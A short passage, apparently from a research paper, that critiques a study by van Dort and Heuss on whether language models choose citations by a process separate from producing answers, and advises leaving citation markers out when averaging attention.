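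van Dort and Heuss conclude that a model may choose its citations by a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. Their evidence is that the vector at the answer was not among the most decisive. This is suggestive at best. They also report that late layers assemble the decision at the last token of the answer, and they did not trace how the model produced the answer itself, so the two processes could share many components. They studied one model with one document at a time. Strengthening the same components on questions with several documents raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right ones from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

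If a model chooses its citations and produces its answer by even partly separate processes, averaging attention over the whole response mixes evidence about the choice of citation, which comes from the citation markers, with evidence about the answer, which comes from the answer's words. In a short reply such as "Kampala [1].", the marker can take up as many tokens as the fact, so it is worth leaving the markers out before averaging.
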